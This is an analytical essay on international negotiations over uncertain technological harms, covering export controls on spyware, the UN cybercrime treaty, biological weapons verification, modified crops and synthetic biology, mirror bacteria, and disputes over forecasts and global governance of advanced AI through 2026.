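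In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the software control so that it would not cover ordinary updates. The researcher could then send her notes to Germany without a licence, but a company selling spyware to a foreign police force would still need one.

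The critics had a commercial interest in fewer licences, and they probably overstated the danger of the international text. European Union members had been applying it since the end of 2014 with much less protest, which suggests that part of the trouble came from the American draft. But the critics acted as sincere objectors would be expected to, naming particular activities that the text covered by mistake and helping to write exemptions for them. Most of the opposition subsided once the members had adopted these exemptions, and nobody had to give up the aim of controlling spyware. The correction still took four years, because Wassenaar also works by consensus and its members change the lists once a year. The United States did not bring its version into force until March 2022.

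### A cybercrime treaty under voting rules

Russia had more success with a cybercrime treaty, which it pursued through a different UN committee. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, traces the treaty to a draft that Russia circulated in October 2017. Two years later Russia, with Belarus, Cambodia, China, Iran and others, sponsored a resolution to begin negotiations. The United States and the European Union opposed it. They preferred the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which Russia had refused to join, and noted that a UN expert group had not yet finished studying the subject. Their opposition would have been enough to stop the proposal in the First Committee's expert groups, but the General Assembly passed it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions.

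Negotiators had to seek consensus, but if they failed, two-thirds of those voting could decide. The opponents had lost the vote on whether to negotiate, so they had a strong reason to bargain over the treaty's terms. They narrowed it considerably. Russia's 2021 draft had included offences related to extremism and subversion, which would have revived the dispute over content. The final text lists eleven kinds of offence, including illegal access to computers, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. The title is also a compromise, pairing "cybercrime" with a long subtitle in the language of information and communications technology that Russia preferred.

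Voting also protected a human rights safeguard. In August 2024 Iran asked the committee to delete a paragraph stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. The committee rejected the request by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, Iran could have blocked the treaty until the paragraph was removed. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it the same way on 24 December 2024. The possibility of a vote had helped produce a consensus that most parties could tolerate.

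Critics think the negotiators tolerated too much. EFF, Human Rights Watch and an alliance of technology companies that includes Microsoft all opposed the final draft. Their main complaint is that governments must help each other collect electronic evidence for any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the suspect used a computer to commit it. In some countries that includes criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. A government may refuse a request, but does not have to, if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex, among other grounds. The critics also warned that the offence of illegal access could catch security researchers, because the convention lets countries decide whether to require proof of dishonest intent. Wassenaar raised the same problem,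 and this time the negotiators left each country to solve it.

Supporters answer that many poorer countries have never joined the 2001 convention and have no quick way to obtain evidence held abroad. More than 70 governments, including Russia, China, Britain and France, signed the new convention in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union. The United States did not sign there. The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's earlier conventions on organised crime and corruption took effect two to three years after signing. At that pace, this one would take effect between late 2027 and mid-2028.

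## Biological weapons checks and synthetic biology

Richard Clarke rejected Russia's 1998 proposal on information weapons partly because he thought nobody could verify a ban. In July 2001 the United States gave a similar reason for rejecting inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. American officials accepted the forecast of harm and called the threat "both real and growing", but they doubted that inspectors would find a violation. In later talks on modified crops and synthetic biology, governments disagreed about the harm itself and about whether the technology was new enough to need its own rules.

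### The American case against inspections

The convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A group of government experts called VEREX then spent two years examining 21 possible ways of checking compliance. They found no single measure sufficient but thought that several in combination could help. According to the Arms Control Association, a special conference accepted that such measures would strengthen the convention. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add binding checks.

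By 2001 the chair, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. Under it, countries would declare certain facilities, such as biodefence sites and high-containment laboratories, and inspectors would visit a random sample of them. A country that suspected a violation could also ask for an investigation. More than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states spoke in favour of using this text as the basis for agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*.

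On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not support the text even with changes. In his speech, which the State Department published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons. Companies make the ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of recognisable plants, so an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites. He argued that countries would declare an almost random set of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that set.

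Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 500 and receives 50 random visits a year. If a secret programme is equally likely to be at any of the 10,000, inspectors have a 0.5% chance of visiting it in a given year and about a 5% chance over ten years, even if they would recognise it on sight. A careful violator could reduce the chance to zero by using an undeclared site.

Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections can deter violators without catching all of them. If the declared sites are the best equipped, a government that avoids them has to move scientists and equipment elsewhere, where foreign intelligence may notice and another country can ask for an investigation. Mahley's argument was strong against random visits but weaker against their combination with declarations and investigations. The Acronym Institute reported that Belgium, speaking for 26 European countries,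 rejected the American conclusion that the protocol's costs would exceed its benefits. Two weeks before his Geneva speech, Mahley had defended American policy at the congressional hearing *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). At the same hearing, James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the original treaty negotiations, called the protocol imperfect but said that completing it would improve American security.

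### Trade secrets and trial inspections

Mahley also argued that inspectors would discover trade secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. This argument is compatible with the claim that inspectors would miss a weapon, because an honest company shows its visitors a working production line, while a violator has time to clean up.

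The American drug industry had made the same complaint for years. Its main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, accepted investigations of specific suspicions but opposed routine visits to plants that nobody suspected. Companies had a legitimate interest in protecting production methods they could not patent or had chosen not to disclose. But they also had reason to overstate the risk, because inspections would have burdened them while benefiting everyone.

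Several governments tested the claim in trial inspections. Britain ran practice inspections at drug and vaccine plants in the early 1990s and reported that a host could protect commercial secrets by controlling what inspectors saw, for example by covering equipment or answering a question with a different document. The trials gave evidence that inspections under the protocol could protect confidential information, but less evidence that they could detect a weapons programme, because none of the hosts was hiding one.

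After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors. The inspectors visited a plant at Al Hakam that Iraq said made animal feed, and they could not prove otherwise. They eventually traced Iraqi imports of tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, which was far more than the country's hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but it denied until August that it had put them into weapons. Exposing the programme took the inspectors four years, even with much greater powers than the protocol would have granted.

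In May 2001 Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, published *House of Cards*, for which industry specialists had examined the draft protocol. They thought the planned teams were too small and the visits too short to tell a legitimate plant from a cheating one. Smithson concluded that governments should hold proper field trials and strengthen the monitoring. Mahley was more pessimistic. He said his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

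Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed, and had made harmless substitutes for anthrax in it. The CIA had also built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials described the projects as defensive and therefore legal. The Nevada factory supported Mahley's claim that a small plant is hard to find. But the projects also gave the United States a reason to avoid inspections even if inspections worked, since other governments might have called the projects a violation.

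On balance the American objection looks sincere, though the government was also protecting its own secrets. Mahley said the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995, and it opposed the text openly instead of asking for more study. The United States was less constructive about a replacement for the protocol. Mahley promised new ideas within months, and the Bush administration offered some, including national laws against germ weapons. But at the review conference that December, the administration also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Other delegations were so angry that the conference adjourned for a year, and governments gave up the negotiations.

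The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Some developing countries wanted the treaty's members to stop restricting exports to one another, and Mahley quoted a demand that "any parallel export control regimes have to be dissolved". Western governments would have found that very hard to accept. Because the United States rejected the text first, it took the blame, and other governments never had to show whether they would have compromised.

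### A working group with five days left

The treaty's members did not return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects, which also include scientific developments and cooperation. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that its December session ended without a final report. The group continued into 2026. In September 2025, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

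Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, described the August 2026 session in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Delegates had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5% of the draft report, which would create two permanent mechanisms, one to review relevant science and the other to help members cooperate on peaceful biology. They had made much less progress on verification. On the last day they were still negotiating a list of possible topics for future discussions of it, although they had agreed on most of the list.

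Iran and the United States both asked for more time that day to consider a proposal on exchanging information, but they were not stalling. The group agreed on a revised version that afternoon.

The group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and would return to where it stood in 2021. Guthrie thought that members at the 2027 review conference would then be reluctant to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates were already asking whether another forum might work better, and Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons. The American objection of 2001 remains largely untested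 because governments have spent little time since then finding out which inspections would work.

### Deciding on modified crops without certainty

During the weapons talks, governments were also negotiating over trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds and animals with genes that breeders could not have combined naturally. They met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to complete a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main UN treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. The Miami Group, six countries that exported or hoped to export modified crops (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay), refused the final package. They feared that importers would use the protocol to hold up bulk shipments of grain and override world trade rules. More than 120 other countries attended, but the talks required consensus and ended without an agreement.

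Governments reached a compromise in Montreal in January 2000. Exporters of grain for food, animal feed or processing avoided the full approval procedure, which applies to organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seeds for planting. In return, the Miami Group accepted clauses on scientific uncertainty for both kinds of import. Article 10.6 provides that a lack of scientific certainty about an organism's possible harm "shall not prevent" an importing country from taking a decision to avoid or minimise that harm. Article 11.8 makes the same provision for grain.

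If a company wants to send modified maize seed to Mexico for the first time, it notifies the Mexican government and supplies information about the seed. Mexico has 270 days from the notification to decide, and its silence does not count as consent. It must base the decision on a scientific risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. If the assessors find that nobody has studied whether the new genes would spread to Mexico's native maize varieties, Mexico can refuse the seed for that reason under Article 10.6 of the Cartagena Protocol, although it has to explain its decision. If the company later completes the study, it can ask for a review under Article 12, and Mexico must respond within 90 days.

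The clause does not require anyone to refuse an import. Mexico could allow the seed despite the uncertainty, and under the protocol's annex on risk assessment, a lack of knowledge does not necessarily indicate either danger or safety. The clause mainly lets each importer act on its own estimate, for its own market, without waiting for experts to agree, so an exporter gains nothing by prolonging the scientific argument.

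Exporters' main objection to the Cartagena Protocol's clause on scientific uncertainty was that an importer may gain by prolonging the uncertainty. Some question about an organism always remains open, so a government that wants to protect its farmers from cheaper maize can cite uncertainty indefinitely. Trade law already had a stricter version of the clause. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and plant and animal health, a country can restrict imports provisionally when the evidence is insufficient, but it has to seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Cartagena Protocol does not require the importer to seek that information, so the importer can wait for the exporter to supply it.

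In June 1999 five European Union governments declared that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the Union had rules on labelling and tracing them. Argentina, Canada and the United States complained to the WTO in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the Union had unduly delayed approvals, and that six countries had banned particular products without an adequate risk assessment, although European scientific committees had already evaluated those products. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries had not joined it.

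The five governments had at least said in advance which rules they required, and the Union adopted those rules in 2003. The European Commission approved a modified sweetcorn the following May, which suggests that some of the delay came from a sincere demand for labels. But the governments had deadlocked over the sweetcorn, and several kept voting against new crops after getting the rules they had asked for. They may have been protecting farmers, but many European voters also disliked modified food whether or not it was imported.

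Precaution can also harm the country that applies it. In 2002, before the protocol took effect, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid while millions of its people were short of food. Its government cited uncertainty about the maize's safety, although Americans had eaten such maize for years. The harm of refusing was immediate and fairly well understood, while any harm from accepting was speculative, so p multiplied by H had to be very large to justify the decision.

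### Whether synthetic biology is new

After agreeing on how to make decisions about modified organisms, governments disagreed about whether synthetic biology was something different. Synthetic biology includes attempts to design organisms and genetic systems, such as microbes that make drugs and simplified artificial cells, much as engineers design machines. In 2010 the members of the biodiversity convention began considering whether it was a "new and emerging issue", a label that can put a subject on the agenda of their scientific advisers.

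Two years earlier, members had adopted seven criteria for the label, including new evidence of unexpected and significant effects on biodiversity, the urgency of the problem, and how far it had spread. Few synthetic organisms had left the laboratory, so there was little evidence of such effects. A government could therefore argue that synthetic biology did not qualify until the organisms were in use, when the label would be much less useful as an early warning. Members argued about this for more than a decade without settling it.

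They had more success in 2016 with an operational definition of synthetic biology, which they endorsed only as a useful starting point for discussion. It called the field "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology" and described the design, manufacture and modification of living things. The phrase suited both sides, since "further development" suggests that the existing rules are enough and "new dimension" suggests that they may not be. The definition worked much better than the early definitions of autonomous weapons because nobody had to accept a ban or an exemption along with it.

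In 2022 members set up a regular process of horizon scanning, in which experts look for technical developments that may matter later, followed by monitoring and assessment. This let them study new organisms without first deciding whether the whole field was new. Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) report in *COP16* that the conference in Cali, Colombia, two years later did not explicitly continue the process, though assessment survived on a smaller scale. The Cali decision, *Synthetic biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2024), restated the commitment to a precautionary approach. Members also asked a new expert group to identify benefits and harms, and ordered a plan to help poorer countries acquire the technology and the skills to use it.

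Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, reported that countries disagreed over further work when the expert group's findings reached the convention's scientific advisory body in Nairobi. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted another expert group, and Egypt, Russia and Costa Rica wanted horizon scanning to continue. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed a new group, and Australia and New Zealand proposed in writing to discontinue the process. Panama said the group was neither useful nor a responsible use of resources. The opponents proposed a paragraph saying that continuing it was "not necessary" at this time.

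Opposing a study group fits the fifth sign of bad faith, blocking research that would settle the matter, but the opponents had a reasonable argument that the work duplicated existing rules. The expert group's report (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) records a view that organisms from current applications resemble the living modified organisms the Cartagena Protocol already covers. This supports Panama and New Zealand, which belong to the protocol, more than Argentina and Australia, which opposed a new process without ever having joined the existing one. The comparison is also of little use for judging artificial cells that biologists may build later, which horizon scanning was meant to detect.

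In Nairobi, Russia called for a precautionary approach to synthetic biology and continued horizon scanning, although in Geneva it had dismissed discussion of future autonomous weapons as speculation. Russia has banned the commercial growing of genetically modified crops since 2016, so it would give up little if governments restricted synthetic organisms. Its willingness to act on an uncertain forecast seems to depend more on how much it would have to give up under a rule than on a general standard of evidence.

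Supporters of stricter assessment also apply an uneven standard. Sirinathsinghji and Lim, writing for Third World Network, which campaigns against many uses of genetic engineering, stress that experts found few demonstrated benefits to biodiversity but a broad range of potential risks. A field at an early stage will have few demonstrated benefits or harms. Comparing its demonstrated benefits with its potential risks therefore makes it look worse than comparing its potential benefits with its potential risks would.

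The Nairobi meeting left most of the disagreements for the full conference in Yerevan, Armenia, that October. The draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity's advisers bracketed both "Adopts" and "Takes note of" before the action plan, so governments had not even agreed whether to approve it. The draft also bracketed the proposal for an expert group and the references to horizon scanning. The conference closed on 31 October with nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology. The convention's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), lists the subject but does not mention the expert group or horizon scanning. *CBD-COP17* (2026), an assessment of the whole conference by Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Green party, concluded that governments had adopted important decisions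 but weakened more far-reaching commitments.

### A warning about mirror life

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about mirror bacteria and called for limits on them, although nobody could yet make one. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Many biological molecules come in two forms that differ like a left and a right glove. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

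Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because organisms recognise one another partly by molecular shape. The human immune system has to cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to mount a full defence, but the enzymes that cut them work poorly on mirror proteins. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many predators would struggle to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, such as glycerol. If they escaped from a laboratory, they might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

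The scientists thought that making such a bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They still recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because drugs made from these can last longer in the body. A long wait usually supports the "too early" argument, but here it also meant that a limit would disrupt little existing work, since no company sold mirror bacteria and few laboratories were trying to build them. C in the earlier inequality was therefore small, and even a low probability of disaster could justify acting.

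Several of the authors had a professional interest in the research they wanted to stop. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks. This is good evidence that she believed the forecast, though it does not make the forecast correct. The authors had also said what would change their minds, but not how much evidence of safety would be enough.

Their warning led to several meetings. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. They met again in June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in September in Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, but its recommendation binds no government. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents of any origin, so it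 would already forbid a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it does not stop a researcher from making one out of curiosity and accidentally releasing it.

Some biologists dispute the forecast or the need to act on it now. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas compared restrictions at this stage to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. His comparison shows how a very early rule could block uses that nobody has thought of, but it fits this proposal less well, because the proposal would limit the creation of a complete, self-reproducing organism and not the chemistry that leads to it. The proposal's time estimate dates from 2024, and advances in automated biological design could shorten it.

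Critics can also dispute the predicted harm. Nobody has tested a mirror bacterium against an immune system, so the predictions rest on experiments with separate mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria. A mirror microbe might find too little usable food to compete in most soils, or the immune system might recognise it in ways the experiments did not show. Researchers can study many of these questions safely with mirror molecules, but building the organism to answer them would create the danger the limit is meant to prevent.

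The most practical disagreement is over how far short of a finished mirror bacterium research should stop. Ting Zhu, a chemist at Westlake University in China, leads a group that in 2022 built a large mirror enzyme that copies genetic information into RNA. He has argued that mirror life is still far off and that broad restrictions would damage useful research on mirror molecules. One aim of that research is to build a mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins. This would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Setting the limit at the ribosome rather than the cell would leave a wider safety margin but do more to hold back medicine.

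Governments could have discussed that choice under the biodiversity convention. The convention's experts included artificial cells, the category closest to mirror life, among five priorities for further study in 2026. When negotiators in Nairobi narrowed the list, they named only two subjects as options, artificial intelligence in biology and uses of synthetic biology for conservation.

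## Forecasts of advanced AI in international talks

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought the danger was probably at least a decade away. Experts on advanced AI disagree much more about timing. Some expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, while others expect its main effects to take decades. Governments could therefore dispute the forecasts honestly. In AI talks, however, the states that refuse rules have mostly argued instead that a young industry needs freedom, that a rival would gain from a slowdown, or that each country should decide for itself.

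### Dates that moved later, then earlier

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal, because a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, may put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 30%.

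The group's dates then moved later, and during 2026 they moved earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even chance before 2029 |
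| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The test for a superhuman AI researcher is harder, because the company would have to prefer relying on AI alone to relying on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As late as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

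The main cause of the November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Applied to METR's full range, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a chance of under 4%, so either that model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high.

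Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of forecasting, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on what AI companies report about their own productivity, so one error could skew several of them. The forecasters said they had published in a hurry and asked readers to point out mistakes.

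The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offered a rival reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun that year and still growing. On a common index of test scores, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems step by step. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited the first speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The second could have come from Anthropic adopting the same technique a year later, in which case progress might stay at its new pace without accelerating further.

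Readers who accept METR's estimate still have to judge two forecasts separately. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps making itself faster. A government could accept that automation is coming soon but doubt that an explosion would follow, or doubt only the timing.

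### Two more disputes about the same models

In November 2026 OpenAI also published how well its models had predicted unseen text since 2022. A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

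Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thought that public information largely explained the bend. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Such a delay would make the first line too flat and the second too steep. Averaged over the whole period, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the slower rate.

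The measure itself is also open to question. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact. For example, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the score. Mowshowitz doubted that this explained the bend, but noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, stressed the same limitation when he published the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both companies released their data as part of a discussion about limits on capability.

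In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks regularly done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after a first attempt and miss the most important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the available marks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

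A sceptic can cite those results as proof that AI still cannot do the job, while a worried reader can compare them with earlier ones. Only a month before, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a test in which Fable 5.2's predecessor averaged 65%. In a still earlier trial, one Epoch researcher found that AI failed all the tasks he gave it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued for scepticism using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compared the length of real tasks that the companies' models could finish 80% of the time with the length implied by extrapolating from METR's tests. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By this measure, if a chart shows a model completing tasks that take a human a week, people using it inside OpenAI can expect it to complete tasks that take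 a little over an hour. METR's own staff are cautious for a different reason. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

These people are behaving as honest forecasters would. They publish their methods, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later and offered prizes for rival scenarios. But a delegation can quote the genuine results that suit it and leave out the rest, like the propagandist in the model by Weatherall and colleagues. In November 2026, there were many such results to quote on either side.

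### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most developed sceptical position in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, and to spread about as slowly. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before they gained much. Similarly, a better AI model does little for a hospital until somebody builds a product around it, shows it is reliable, and changes how doctors work. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

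They also distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. In their view, a highly capable AI is dangerous mainly if somebody gives it power over important decisions, so they would rely on ordinary controls such as audits, restricted access and human supervision. They argue against policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse.

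There is good evidence that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sincerely doubt forecasts of rapid AI progress. "AI as Normal Technology" recommends research and reporting that would reduce uncertainty, including monitoring of how people use AI. Someone stalling would have little reason to ask for data that could prove them wrong. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also published a list of points on which they agreed with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides accepted that if AGI arrived in the next few years, it would not be a normal technology, and that transparency and stronger government expertise were worthwhile in any case.

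The best reply is that the limits on diffusion may not apply to AI research. A company that uses its own models to write code and run experiments does not have to wait for hospitals, regulators or customers. If most of the acceleration happens inside a few companies, AI could improve enormously while the rest of the economy barely adjusts, and outsiders might see little of it until late. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the first serious evidence of this, which is why the forecasts changed so much in response.

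Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that research is messy work too. Experiments need scarce computing power, results are ambiguous, and Epoch's tasks are much closer to real research than most benchmarks. The main question is therefore how far AI can speed up research before something else becomes the bottleneck. Another year of data from inside AI companies would help to settle it, if they share it.

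### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first in a series of AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned in a joint declaration of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included China and the United States. They gave no date for such harm, but they agreed to support a scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report. At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

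The mood changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, writes that the summit concentrated on investment and that the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Their reasons differed. The British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in a speech that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). He also warned of authoritarian governments using AI for espionage and propaganda, so he was already combining an argument about a young industry with one about rivals.

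The United States repeated its objection at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, which more than 80 countries and organisations supported. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Occasion | Government | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | United States | Declined to sign | Early rules would harm the industry; competition |
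| Paris, February 2025 | Britain | Declined to sign | Text too vague on governance and security |
| UN Security Council, September 2025 | United States | Rejected central control of AI | Sovereignty |
| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | United States | Voted against appointing the scientific panel | Beyond the UN's mandate |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | United States | Signed, but rejected global governance | Bureaucracy and central control |
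| Washington, September 2026 | United States | Refused to govern AI with China | Competition; doubt about the danger |

None of these refusals depended on a definition, and only the last attacked a forecast of harm. The closest to a "too early" argument is in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Kraus quotes as saying that AI "is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The Action Plan treats the industry as young and predicts fast growth, not slow progress.

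Kraus also shows that American pressure does not explain the whole change. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. After the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million, France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for these models, a year before Donald Trump's re-election. The three governments defended the industry fairly openly. They wanted companies to regulate themselves so that Europeans could compete in what they called "the global race of AI".

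### The UN panel and the safety report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research each year without recommending policy. It covers only non-military uses of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, beginning in Geneva in July 2026.

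These institutions demand little of governments. The panel cannot regulate anything, and the Geneva meeting produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated text that governments would have to accept. The United States objected anyway. In the Security Council that September, Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and appealed to the independence and sovereignty of nations. The following February, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence.

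The American government's vote against a panel of experts is weak evidence of bad faith, although it resembles two signs of it, refusing a cheap measure and blocking research. The government said that the UN was the wrong body. It did not ask other countries to wait for better science and then obstruct that science, and it kept its own institute for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has also been hostile to many international organisations unrelated to AI, so it would probably have voted the same way whatever it thought about AGI.

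The second International AI Safety Report had appeared earlier that month. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 experts described an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, much like Collingridge's. They gave no single date for AGI and said that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue steadily or accelerate.

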